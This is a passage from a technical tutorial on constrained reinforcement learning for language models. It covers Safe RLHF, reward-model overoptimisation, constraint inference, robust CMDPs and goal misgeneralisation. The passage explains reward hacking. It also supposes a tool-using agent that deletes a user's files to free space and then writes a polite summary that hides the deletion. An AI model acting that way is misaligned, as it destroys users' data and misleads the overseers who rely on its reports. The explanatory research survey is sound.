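maximise E[ R(y, x) ] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

They can't guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they replace it with a limit on the average, E[ C(y, x) ] ≤ d. After each round of PPO, the program updates the multiplier from a moving average of recent costs:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − d)

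With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. The update is applied to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. PPO optimises the combined score (R − λC) / (1 + λ), rescaled as in PPO-Lagrangian. The program splits the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, so the penalty's weight stays the same as λ changes.

In the 2023 experiment, Dai and colleagues began with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They ran the procedure three times, with the limit d set to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the training data.

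Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. When people compared responses in pairs, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than the original model for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 245 and 268 points. All of these figures are for answers to single questions, not longer conversations.

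The harm figure is much stronger evidence because it comes from people rather than from the cost model. On test data, the cost model classified 96% of responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in later rounds, perhaps because the attacks had produced harder cases. The human judgements were also noisy. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety judgements. They agreed on 62% when giving a single overall preference, which supports asking about helpfulness and safety separately.

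Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjustable multiplier. This fits the earlier evidence that good weights are hard to find. The multiplier may not have produced the whole fall in harm from 53% to 2%, since each round also brought new prompts and new human judgements.

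### What an average over prompts permits

Suppose a language model's responses have a cost of −1 on 95% of prompts and 19 on the other 5%. The average is

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 19 = 0

This model meets a limit of 0 on average cost, although its cost model rates one response in 20 as almost certainly harmful. A stricter limit can still allow such cases. For example, costs of −4 on 95% of prompts and 16 on the rest average −3, which is the limit Safe RLHF used in its later rounds.

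Dai and colleagues introduced d to control the probability of harmful responses, but limiting the average score controls it only loosely. If no score can fall below −20, an average of −3 guarantees only that at most 85% of responses score above 0. The actual figure was 2.45%, far below that bound.

Training can still exploit the loophole. Lowering a safe response's cost from −4 to −8 only reduces the estimated chance that people would call it harmful from 1.8% to 0.03%. But if the costs of 19 responses each fall by 1 point, the cost of a twentieth can rise by 19 points without changing the average. The optimal policy places that rise where a harmful answer adds the most helpfulness, just as the robot used its whole budget on urgent deliveries.

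One remedy is to limit the share of harmful responses, with a cost of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The model in the example would then have an average cost of 0.05, and a limit of 0.01 would rule it out. But an insult would count as much as instructions for a weapon. The finer scores also help training. When Dai and colleagues took the cost from a plain safety classifier, which hadn't learned from comparisons, harmlessness improved much less. Designers could combine the two by training on the scores and adjusting the multiplier based on the share of harmful responses.

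### Stricter guarantees

A trained model may also exceed its limit on average cost by chance, because training uses only a sample of prompts and responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Meeting the limit with high confidence requires a safety margin, so training has to aim for an average cost below the limit.

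Suppose designers test 1,000 responses and the costs have a standard deviation of 5. To be 95% confident that the true average cost is at most 0, they need a sample average of about −0.26 or lower. This margin accounts for sampling error, but not for errors in the cost model or harm concentrated in a few prompts.

Other researchers have tried to do without reward and cost models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that learn directly from human comparisons. Because people may keep talking to a language model, the paper treats their interactions as an endless series with discounted rewards and costs. It proves that both algorithms converge to the best feasible policy, and that the training steps and human comparisons they need grow only polynomially with the required accuracy.

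Without a reward model, the program needs another way to identify which changes improve the policy. It can make small random changes, collect human feedback on the resulting responses, and move the policy in the direction that people preferred. But some of the randomly changed policies may be harmful, even if the policy they came from is safe.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the trial policies, to meet all the harmlessness limits. Its algorithm, which borrows from interior-point methods, does so with high probability. Those methods approach a limit from the safe side without crossing it. This requirement is stricter than CPO's, which allowed each policy to exceed the budget by a bounded amount. However, the constraints are still those of a CMDP, so they limit expected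 totals and don't prevent harm from concentrating in a few prompts.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

The robot that moved to the uncovered corridor exploited a gap in its cost signal, and a language model can exploit gaps in a reward model in the same way. The reward model's score keeps rising during training, but after a while people like the responses less. Researchers call this overoptimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

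In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward model overoptimization without collecting new human judgements at every stage. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to compare pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models on these comparisons. They then trained a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

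*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimisation to uncertainty in the reward model's scores, which are learned from a finite set of comparisons, and to training that moves the language model towards responses unlike those in the comparisons. The paper proposes choosing the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward model, much as the robot's designers planned for the worst sensor.

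A search for high scores favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will have an error of about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 responses the error rises to about 3.9, so the score goes up while the quality stays the same. If the errors also favour something people dislike, such as padding, quality falls. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives wordy answers and invented facts that suggest expertise as two examples of overoptimisation.

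A cost model is just as vulnerable, because training favours helpful but harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. A limit on its scores does not prevent this.

### Stopping at the proxy point

Moskovitz and colleagues use constraints to stop overoptimisation. Above a certain score, which they call the proxy point, further increases make the language model's responses worse, so they train the model to reach that score but not exceed it.

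In the experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation and was rewarded on two scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote, and the intent score measures whether the two lines have the same purpose, such as asking a question.

To find the proxy points, the scores at which response quality peaks, the researchers first trained the model on one score at a time, with no KL penalty, and regularly measured the quality of its responses. Quality rose and then fell as each score increased. Next they fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores. Finally they took the highest point on the surface, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. This point differed from the two peaks they had found separately, because the scores are correlated, and using it gave better results in training.

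They then compared several objectives:

| Method | What the training tries to do |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the scores, with a limit on KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the weighted squared distance of each score from its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum, with each score at most its proxy point and a limit on KL divergence |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each score at least its proxy point |
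| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each score equal to its proxy point |

The last two methods reverse the usual roles. Staying close to the starting model becomes the objective, and the reward models become constraints. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can be negative, so training pushes a score back down if it goes past its proxy point. (Ordinary RLHF often has a constraint too. Many programs raise the weight on the KL penalty when the divergence exceeds a target and lower it otherwise, which makes the weight a multiplier.)

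Over five random seeds, ξ-PPO and μ-PPO produced the best responses, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. With μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO was less stable and did worse than both. The comparison was fair to PPO because the researchers chose its weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO remained more stable than PPO when they trained for three times as long.

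The location of the proxy point mattered. When the thresholds were 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. When they were 10% higher, training overoptimised the scores and quality suffered.

Finding the proxy points this way takes many runs, so the researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run. The Nelder–Mead search method proposed new thresholds based on how good the responses were at the previous ones. It performed well with far less total computation, although one search stopped at a local optimum. The researchers caution that few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so the search may have started from a good point.

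"Quality" in these results was the average of six automatic measures, three of overlap with the human-written line and three of variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures because optimising either reward too far could lower these scores, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment shows that constraints can hold a score at a useful level when designers can measure what they want. With real users, designers would need repeated human evaluation to find that level, and might have to start again whenever the reward model or the prompts changed.

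The threshold also applies to an average score, so a model could reach 0.23 by overoptimising half of its responses and neglecting the rest. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method as a baseline. It replaced the two automatic scores with one reward model based on a language model, and used a gold model to locate the proxy point.

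### Learning a constraint without a cost model

Safe RLHF needs a lot of computer memory, because it trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of trained models from three to two. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a property of the best policy π for a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β:

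r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Here π_ref is the starting model. The implied reward for a response depends on the factor by which training has made it more likely. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely has an implied reward of 0.23, apart from the constant. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the human comparisons.

The constrained problem has an obstacle. The training needs comparisons based on r − λc, but people compare helpfulness and harm separately. Du and colleagues first train a model π_r on helpfulness alone. The implied cost of a response then follows from how much less likely the final model makes it:

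c(x, y) = (β/λ) ln( π_r(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

The second stage adjusts π until these implied costs fit the comparisons of harm. The program then raises or lowers λ depending on whether people judge new responses to be safe, and repeats the stage.

Du and colleagues prove that both the loss of reward and the constraint violation shrink towards zero with more rounds, more safety judgements and enough comparisons of the right kinds of response. Both are measured with the true reward and cost, so the theorem accounts for learning these from limited data. It assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the final one. The bound also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, so the bound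 is too large to be useful for a real language model.

A second algorithm encourages the model to try responses that the comparisons don't cover and collects new comparisons as it goes. Its guarantee no longer depends on how well the original data cover the possible responses, but it still depends on how many there are.

Most of the experiments fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the method a fixed penalty. One version started from the model trained with λ = 2, adjusted λ for less than an hour, and scored considerably higher than that model. It used one of the cost models released with Safe RLHF, so it saved less memory.

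In these experiments, Beaver-v3 still scored better than the new models on test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. The new models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. These scores came from a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so they may favour Beaver-v3 and the version that learned from a related cost model.

### Convergence to a learned objective

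Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, seek a guarantee for the final policy. They address the oscillation of Lagrangian training with updates that anticipate the next step. In practice, the program replaces the latest excess gₜ in the multiplier update with

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁

If the excess has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, so the multiplier rises more slowly before the cost reaches its limit. Over time, these corrections add up to the same effect as the proportional term in PID control.

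Li and colleagues prove that if the policy can take any form, the final policy converges to the best feasible one, with the remaining error shrinking by at least a constant factor at each step. For a policy with a limited number of parameters, such as a neural network, they prove under further assumptions that the final policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on errors in the updates. In a small example with two actions, where the policy may choose the higher-reward action at most 30% of the time, their method settled on the optimum while the standard method kept oscillating.

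The researchers also trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The new method met the safety limit and earned competitive rewards, while standard training ended with worse safety scores. But they deliberately chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable. The policy's step size was about five times what Dai and colleagues had used, and the multiplier's was at least 12 times. The result shows that the new method tolerates large step sizes, but not whether it would beat standard training with well-chosen ones.

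The same reward and cost models supplied the training signal and the final scores, so a language model that had learned to exploit their errors would have scored well on both. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

The convergence theorem has the same limitation, because it takes the learned reward and cost as given. For the robot with the faulty sensor, it would guarantee that training settles at 40% crossings.

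### Constraints learned from text

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning both the reward and the costs from examples of good and bad behaviour. In a text adventure, picking up a key is a good example and drinking poison is a bad one. In a conversation, a bad example might contain an insult or someone's private information. A constraint such as "do not reveal private data" becomes a cost function, perhaps a neural network that scores each possible next word given the preceding text. Although the title refers to natural language constraints, the learned constraint may therefore be a set of numbers rather than a sentence that a person could check.

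The policy then learns through a modified version of CPO, with one multiplier for each constraint. Training varies the conditions, for example by adding spelling mistakes or text designed to provoke toxic replies, and uses CVaR to focus on the worst outcomes. CVaR would help limit harm concentrated in a few prompts. The model with a cost of 19 on 5% of prompts has a mean cost of 19 over its worst 5%, so even a generous limit on that mean would rule it out.

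Chua and colleagues tested their framework in a text-based navigation task where the dangerous areas moved. The agent broke fewer constraints after the change, and a small language model fine-tuned with the learned constraints broke none. The researchers call this a proof of concept. The task has clear boundaries between safe and dangerous places, so it gives little evidence about constraints on which people disagree.

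They also argue that constrained training reduces reward hacking, because the algorithm penalises gaining reward by breaking a constraint. This works only when the cost function detects the violation. A cost function that detects insults, for instance, wouldn't stop a language model from earning reward with invented facts.

Harm is harder to recognise when an agent uses tools, because a single task may involve dozens of actions before the agent writes its answer. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files to free up space, finishes the task and writes a polite summary. A cost model given only the summary would assign it a low cost, and training would not penalise the deletion. Designers would have to apply the cost to each action, as in the original CMDP, and have the program record what each action did as well as what the agent wrote about it.

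## Inferring objectives and constraints from observed behaviour

An agent's behaviour can also be evidence of its objective. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for a reward that would explain examples of behaviour, called demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the constrained version as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they follow. This is useful when people obey rules that nobody has written down. Similar methods might help an auditor who can watch an agent but can't see how its designers trained it.

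### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that they know the reward and search for what the demonstrator was avoiding. They allow for imperfect demonstrators with a noisy-choice model, in which the probability of a trajectory ξ (a full sequence of states and actions) grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

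P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z if ξ breaks no constraint, and 0 otherwise

The probability of a permitted trajectory is exp(R)/Z, where R is the trajectory's reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding some trajectories makes Z smaller, so the remaining ones become more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

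The candidates are bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as a type of floor. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate how often a demonstrator with no extra constraints would break each candidate ban.
2. Discard every ban that any demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining ban that removes the most probability.
4. Recalculate and repeat, until the next ban would bring the predicted trajectories only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones, as measured by KL divergence.

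Suppose the delivery robot has a third route through a garden, with a reward of 2, and every demonstration uses the slow route. Without constraints, the model predicts the fast route in 98.2% of runs, the slow route in 1.8% and the garden in 0.03%. Banning the fast route cuts the KL divergence from 4.02 to 0.02. Banning the garden too would reduce it by less than 0.02, which is below the minimum of 0.1 used in Scobee and Sastry's main experiments, so the algorithm stops. The garden may also be off limits, but the robot would rarely go there even if it were allowed.

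Choosing bans one at a time can miss the best combination, but the resulting set always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where shorter trips earned more reward. From 100 demonstrations, it found constraints on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the demonstrators had almost no reason to make that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers learned the reward from earlier walks across the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three clear ones.

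The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If a robot crosses the corridor in 20% of its runs, the algorithm treats crossing as allowed and can't infer any limit on crossings.

### Penalties and budgets

In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) infer constraints as penalties instead of bans. Their method finds the reward that best explains the demonstrations and treats the difference between it and the known reward as the penalty.

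For a robot that crosses in 20% of its runs, the log-odds of the fast route are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so under the noisy-choice model the fast route is worth 1.39 less than the slow one. Its known reward is 4 higher, so the inferred penalty is 4 + 1.39 = 5.39. This is the same weight that matched the budget of 0.2 for an agent with an entropy bonus.

In the experiments, each constraint violation had a penalty of 50, and actions failed at random 10% of the time. With ten sets of 100 demonstrations, the method almost never reported constraints that didn't exist and rarely underestimated real ones. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, it did better than their algorithm with few demonstrations and about as well with more.

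However, if the demonstrator was following a budget, the inferred penalty is right only for the current reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes its method as the first to recover limits on cumulative cost, as in a CMDP. The method can learn only one cost function, and it too needs a known reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint produce the same trajectories. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

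### Learning from what the expert didn't do

More recent methods represent the constraint with a neural network, which can give a trajectory a score between 0 and 1 instead of strictly testing whether it is allowed, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Many of these methods alternate between training the constraint and training a policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version in which the program looks for the cost function that best separates the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. It then retrains the policy to earn as much reward as it can under that cost. If the expert walks around a lawn and the policy cuts across it, the program raises the cost of crossing the lawn.

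A policy that learns this way may have to break a constraint before the program can discover it. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) address a related trade-off between being too cautious and imitating rewarding behaviour that may include unsafe steps. Their algorithm scores each action on expected reward and the safety of the states involved.

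Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer constraints from an expert's demonstrations and simulate unsafe behaviour instead of trying it. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the environment responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to short stretches of the expert's behaviour and keeps the changes that it predicts would have earned more reward. An optimal expert would have made these changes if they were allowed, so each altered stretch must break a constraint somewhere. The program trains a neural network to classify the altered stretches as unsafe and the demonstrations as safe.

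The researchers tested the method in four mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured accuracy by dividing the area that was both unsafe and marked unsafe by the area that was either. The new method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two earlier methods that also used data from policies that might break the constraints. For every method, the researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the test measures how well each method located the obstacles, not how well it estimated their size. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time in unsafe areas when using the new method's maps, and 14% to 21% when using maps from the better of the two earlier methods.

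On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with that earlier method. For example, a four-legged robot with a blocked area spent 15 of every 1,000 steps in violation instead of 82, and earned slightly more reward.

The reasoning about better alternatives works for limits that apply at every step, but it would fail for the delivery robot's average budget. On a day when the robot takes the slow route, crossing would earn 4 more, so the program would classify crossing as forbidden, even though the robot crosses on one day in five.

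### Two explanations for one crossing in five

Suppose an auditor sees the robot take the fast route in 20% of its runs and doesn't know its reward. The robot might prefer the fast route and have a budget of 0.2. Or it might have no constraint, slightly prefer the slow route and choose noisily, with log-odds of −1.39 for the fast route. Both explanations give the same occupancy measure, and if the robot chooses its route independently for each delivery, the auditor can't distinguish them by observing more runs.

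The designers could tell the two apart by changing the reward or the budget and retraining. The table is based on the assumption that each extra unit of reward for the fast route raises the noisy robot's log-odds of taking that route by 1.

| Change before retraining | Crossings with a budget of 0.2 | Crossings with noisy choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Fast route pays 1 more | 20% | 40% |
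| Fast route pays 4 more | 20% | 93% |
| Fast route pays 2 less | 20% | 3% |
| Budget rises to 0.4 | 40% | 20% |
| Designers remove the budget | 100% | 20% |

A small change in reward may not settle the question. If the robot is so noisy that it takes 100 units of reward to shift the log-odds of crossing by 1, adding 4 to the reward raises crossings only to 20.6%, which is too small a change to detect in 1,000 runs. Raising the budget is a clearer test. Lowering it is less useful, because a noisy robot may also have a budget that it never reaches. With a budget of 0.3, it would still cross in 20% of runs, and cutting the budget to 0.1 would reduce that to 10%, the same as for the other robot.

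These tests require retraining. A finished policy usually doesn't receive the reward or the budget as an input, so changing either number without retraining wouldn't change what the robot does.

### What behaviour can identify

Even without constraints, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every action earns the same, for example, every policy is optimal. Noise helps here, because the frequency of each choice shows how strongly the agent prefers it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs that the behaviour of an unconstrained agent with an entropy bonus of known weight determines its reward, except for changes of the form

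r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[ η(s′) ]

where η is any function of the state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel out except for η at the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this result generally no longer holds when the agent is at the limit set by a constraint. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The second action's reward is 2 higher, and without the limit the agent would choose it 88% of the time. With the limit, any reward difference of about 1.1 or more produces the same 75%. Likewise, if a delivery robot has reached its budget, its behaviour doesn't show how much more reward it gets from the fast route.

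An inferred reward may also contain a penalty that stands in for a limit, as the penalty of 5.39 did for the robot's budget, and that penalty may be wrong once the limits or the environment change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward gives the right behaviour under every possible limit and all small changes to the environment's transition probabilities only if it equals the true reward, apart from a constant. Demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee such a match if the environment has more than one state and any reward function is possible. Researchers can sometimes solve the problem by ruling out most reward functions in advance.

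An experiment on a 36-cell grid tested how much it matters to account for an expert's constraints when inferring its rewards. Two cells gave a reward of 0.5, and the expert could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. The researchers inferred rewards from the expert's exact occupancy measure, both with and without considering these limits. They then trained new policies on these rewards and measured how far each fell short of the best policy for the true objective.

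| Inference method | Cells that may have a reward | Shortfall with the original limits | Shortfall with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the limits | Edge cells | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Includes the limits | All cells | Below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits | Edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | All cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The reward in the last row would be the most misleading for an auditor. Its result was within 0.01 of the best under the original limits, but was the worst of the four once the researchers removed those limits.

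An auditor can still check a stated budget by counting crossings, without knowing why the robot crosses. The auditor needs more evidence to predict what the robot would do if its designers raised the reward or moved it to another building. The auditor could ask for the stated objective and for copies retrained with different rewards and budgets, although tests on those copies would provide evidence about the training procedure rather than the policy in use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest learning from several experts in different environments and under different constraints. An absence of violations is also weak evidence that a constraint exists, because a robot that never enters the corridor may just have nothing to deliver there.

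### Inferring what the user expected

Identifying the reward that an agent maximises does not establish whether its designers wanted the resulting behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat the stated reward as evidence of what the user wanted. A user chooses a reward that should produce the right behaviour in the environment as they imagine it. If they are wrong about the environment, the same reward may produce different behaviour.

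The user's expectations are limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never" or "at least sometimes". A reward is misspecified if it looks right in the user's model but some optimal policy in the real environment violates one of these expectations.

Sometimes no reward works both in the environment the user imagines and in the real one. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has them the wrong way round. If reward is tied to actions and the agent can't act after pressing a switch, it can earn reward only for the press itself. Any reward that looks right to the user then encourages the agent to press the switch that leads to the unsafe state. Rewarding the agent for reaching the safe state would avoid the problem.

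The proposed algorithm works backwards from the stated reward and the user's model of the environment. If the user expects the agent to behave optimally, two conclusions follow:

- A state that the user wants the agent to avoid can't appear in any policy that is optimal in the user's model.
- A state that the user wants the agent to visit must appear in all of them.

Linear programs based on occupancy measures use these rules to list the states that the user might want the agent to avoid or visit. Another linear program looks for a policy in the real environment that respects both lists. If it can't find one, the algorithm asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

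Suppose a company thinks that the corridor's doors are locked, so it rewards fast delivery and sets no cost for crossing the corridor. In the company's model of the building, the robot always takes the slow route. The doors are in fact open, and an ordinary agent would use the corridor in every run. The algorithm would list the corridor as a place the company might want the robot to avoid, and keep the robot on the slow route. If building work blocked that route, the algorithm would ask the company whether the corridor was off limits.

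Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid problem, each in four sizes with five random layouts. It used 1.4 to 14.3 questions on average, depending on the problem and size, and took 3 to 225 seconds. An earlier question-based method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, took less than a second but violated 0.9 to 6 expectations on average. The researchers had simplified that method by replacing its main inference step with their own lists of states, so the comparison provides little evidence about the original.

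The new algorithm is designed to break no expectations. As printed, however, its condition for states that the agent must visit requires only a frequency of zero or more, which every policy satisfies, so it presumably needs a positive minimum. The guarantee also relies on exact knowledge of the user's beliefs and on correct answers, which came from the test program rather than from people. Learning those beliefs from the stated reward would be difficult for the same reason as learning a reward from behaviour. For example, a company that sets no penalty for crossing may think the doors are locked, or it may not mind if the robot uses the corridor.

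## Behaviour outside the training conditions

A company that is wrong about its own building trains its robot for conditions the robot won't meet. A company that is right about its building ends up in the same position when the building changes. Either robot may stay within its budget throughout training and exceed it in use, because the expected cost J_c(π) depends on more than the policy. It also depends on which situations come up and how the environment responds to each action. For a task with several kinds of run,

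expected cost = Σ (share of runs of kind i) × (average cost in runs of kind i)

Training checks this sum only for the shares that occurred in training.

The best policy for the robot with routine and urgent deliveries crossed only on urgent ones, which made up half of the total in training. It meets its budget only while that share stays at half or less. If a flu outbreak makes 90% of deliveries urgent, the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 0.36. A policy that crosses equally often on both kinds earns less reward in training, but its expected cost stays at 0.2 whatever the mix.

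Mistakes about how the environment responds can do more damage because their effects last for the rest of the run. Suppose a simulator leaves out a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking a machine at each step and makes every later step cost 1. At γ = 0.99, a policy with no cost in the simulator then has an expected discounted cost of about 9 on the real machine, out of a possible 100. More test runs in the same simulator would still measure a cost of 0.

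### A budget for every environment in a set

In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designers list the environments they consider possible and require the policy to stay within budget in all of them. If U is this uncertainty set, and each P in it is one possible set of transition probabilities, the problem is:

maximise (lowest J(π, P) over all P in U)

subject to (highest J_c(π, P) over all P in U) ≤ d

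*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses this formulation. Its motivating example is a robot whose equipment ages or breaks, so that an action that worked well in an ideal simulator uses more energy or has unexpected effects. The environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. For example, a worn battery might slow deliveries while a crowd makes crossings more dangerous, and the policy has to allow for both.

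Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 1 for each person it meets in the corridor. It met one person per crossing in training, but the corridor may get busier. The table shows the best policy for each level of crowding that the designers plan for.

| People per crossing, at most | Share of runs on the fast route | Expected reward | Cost if it meets two | Cost if it meets four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
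| 1 | 20% | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5% | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Planning for two people lowers the expected reward by 0.4, and the robot then uses only half of its budget on an ordinary day. The guarantee also covers only environments in the set, so the robot in the second row still uses twice its budget if it meets four people. If the set is so wide that it includes an environment where even the slow route exceeds the budget of 0.2, no policy is feasible.

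The designers can treat the mix of deliveries in the same way. If the set contains every possible mix of routine and urgent deliveries, the worst mix consists entirely of whichever kind has the higher cost. The robust budget then amounts to a separate limit of 0.2 for each kind.

Planning for the worst case also weakens the theory behind Lagrangian training. The proof of a zero duality gap relied on a single policy that produces the average of two occupancy measures. With several possible environments, a policy has a different occupancy measure in each, and the policy that produces the average in one generally doesn't in another. A zero gap is also called strong duality, hence the phrase "without strong duality" in the paper's title. According to the paper, work on robust reinforcement learning usually leaves constraints out, so designers have fewer tested methods to choose from than for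 an ordinary CMDP.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The robot in the busier corridor does exactly what it did in training. Other agents adapt sensibly to new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues produced the classic example in 2021 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the far right, still dodging enemies. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which earned full reward as long as the coin was there. The agent made this mistake less often when the coin was elsewhere in some of its training levels.

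The reward was sound, since it depended on the coin in both versions of the game. Designers can tell goal misgeneralisation from a badly stated objective by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original reward. Flipping the Lego block scored well, so the formula was wrong. The agent that ran past the coin scored badly because it had learned the wrong goal from a sound formula. A low score can also come from a lack of skill, as it would for an agent that fell into a pit.

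*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the change in conditions that leads to goal misgeneralisation as an increase in the proportion of levels where the true goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour. This proportion is α in training and rises to β in deployment. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0, and does the most harm when β is close to 1. Suppose an agent is meant to reach a coin but always runs to the end of the level, and earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere. If α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, it loses 1% of the possible reward in training and 99% in deployment.

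A 1% loss in average reward puts little pressure on the agent to learn the right goal. Minimax regret training instead tries to minimize the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent earns. On a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that runs past it loses the entire reward, and that loss counts in full however rare such levels are. The training levels must still include at least one like this, so the designers have to think of moving the coin.

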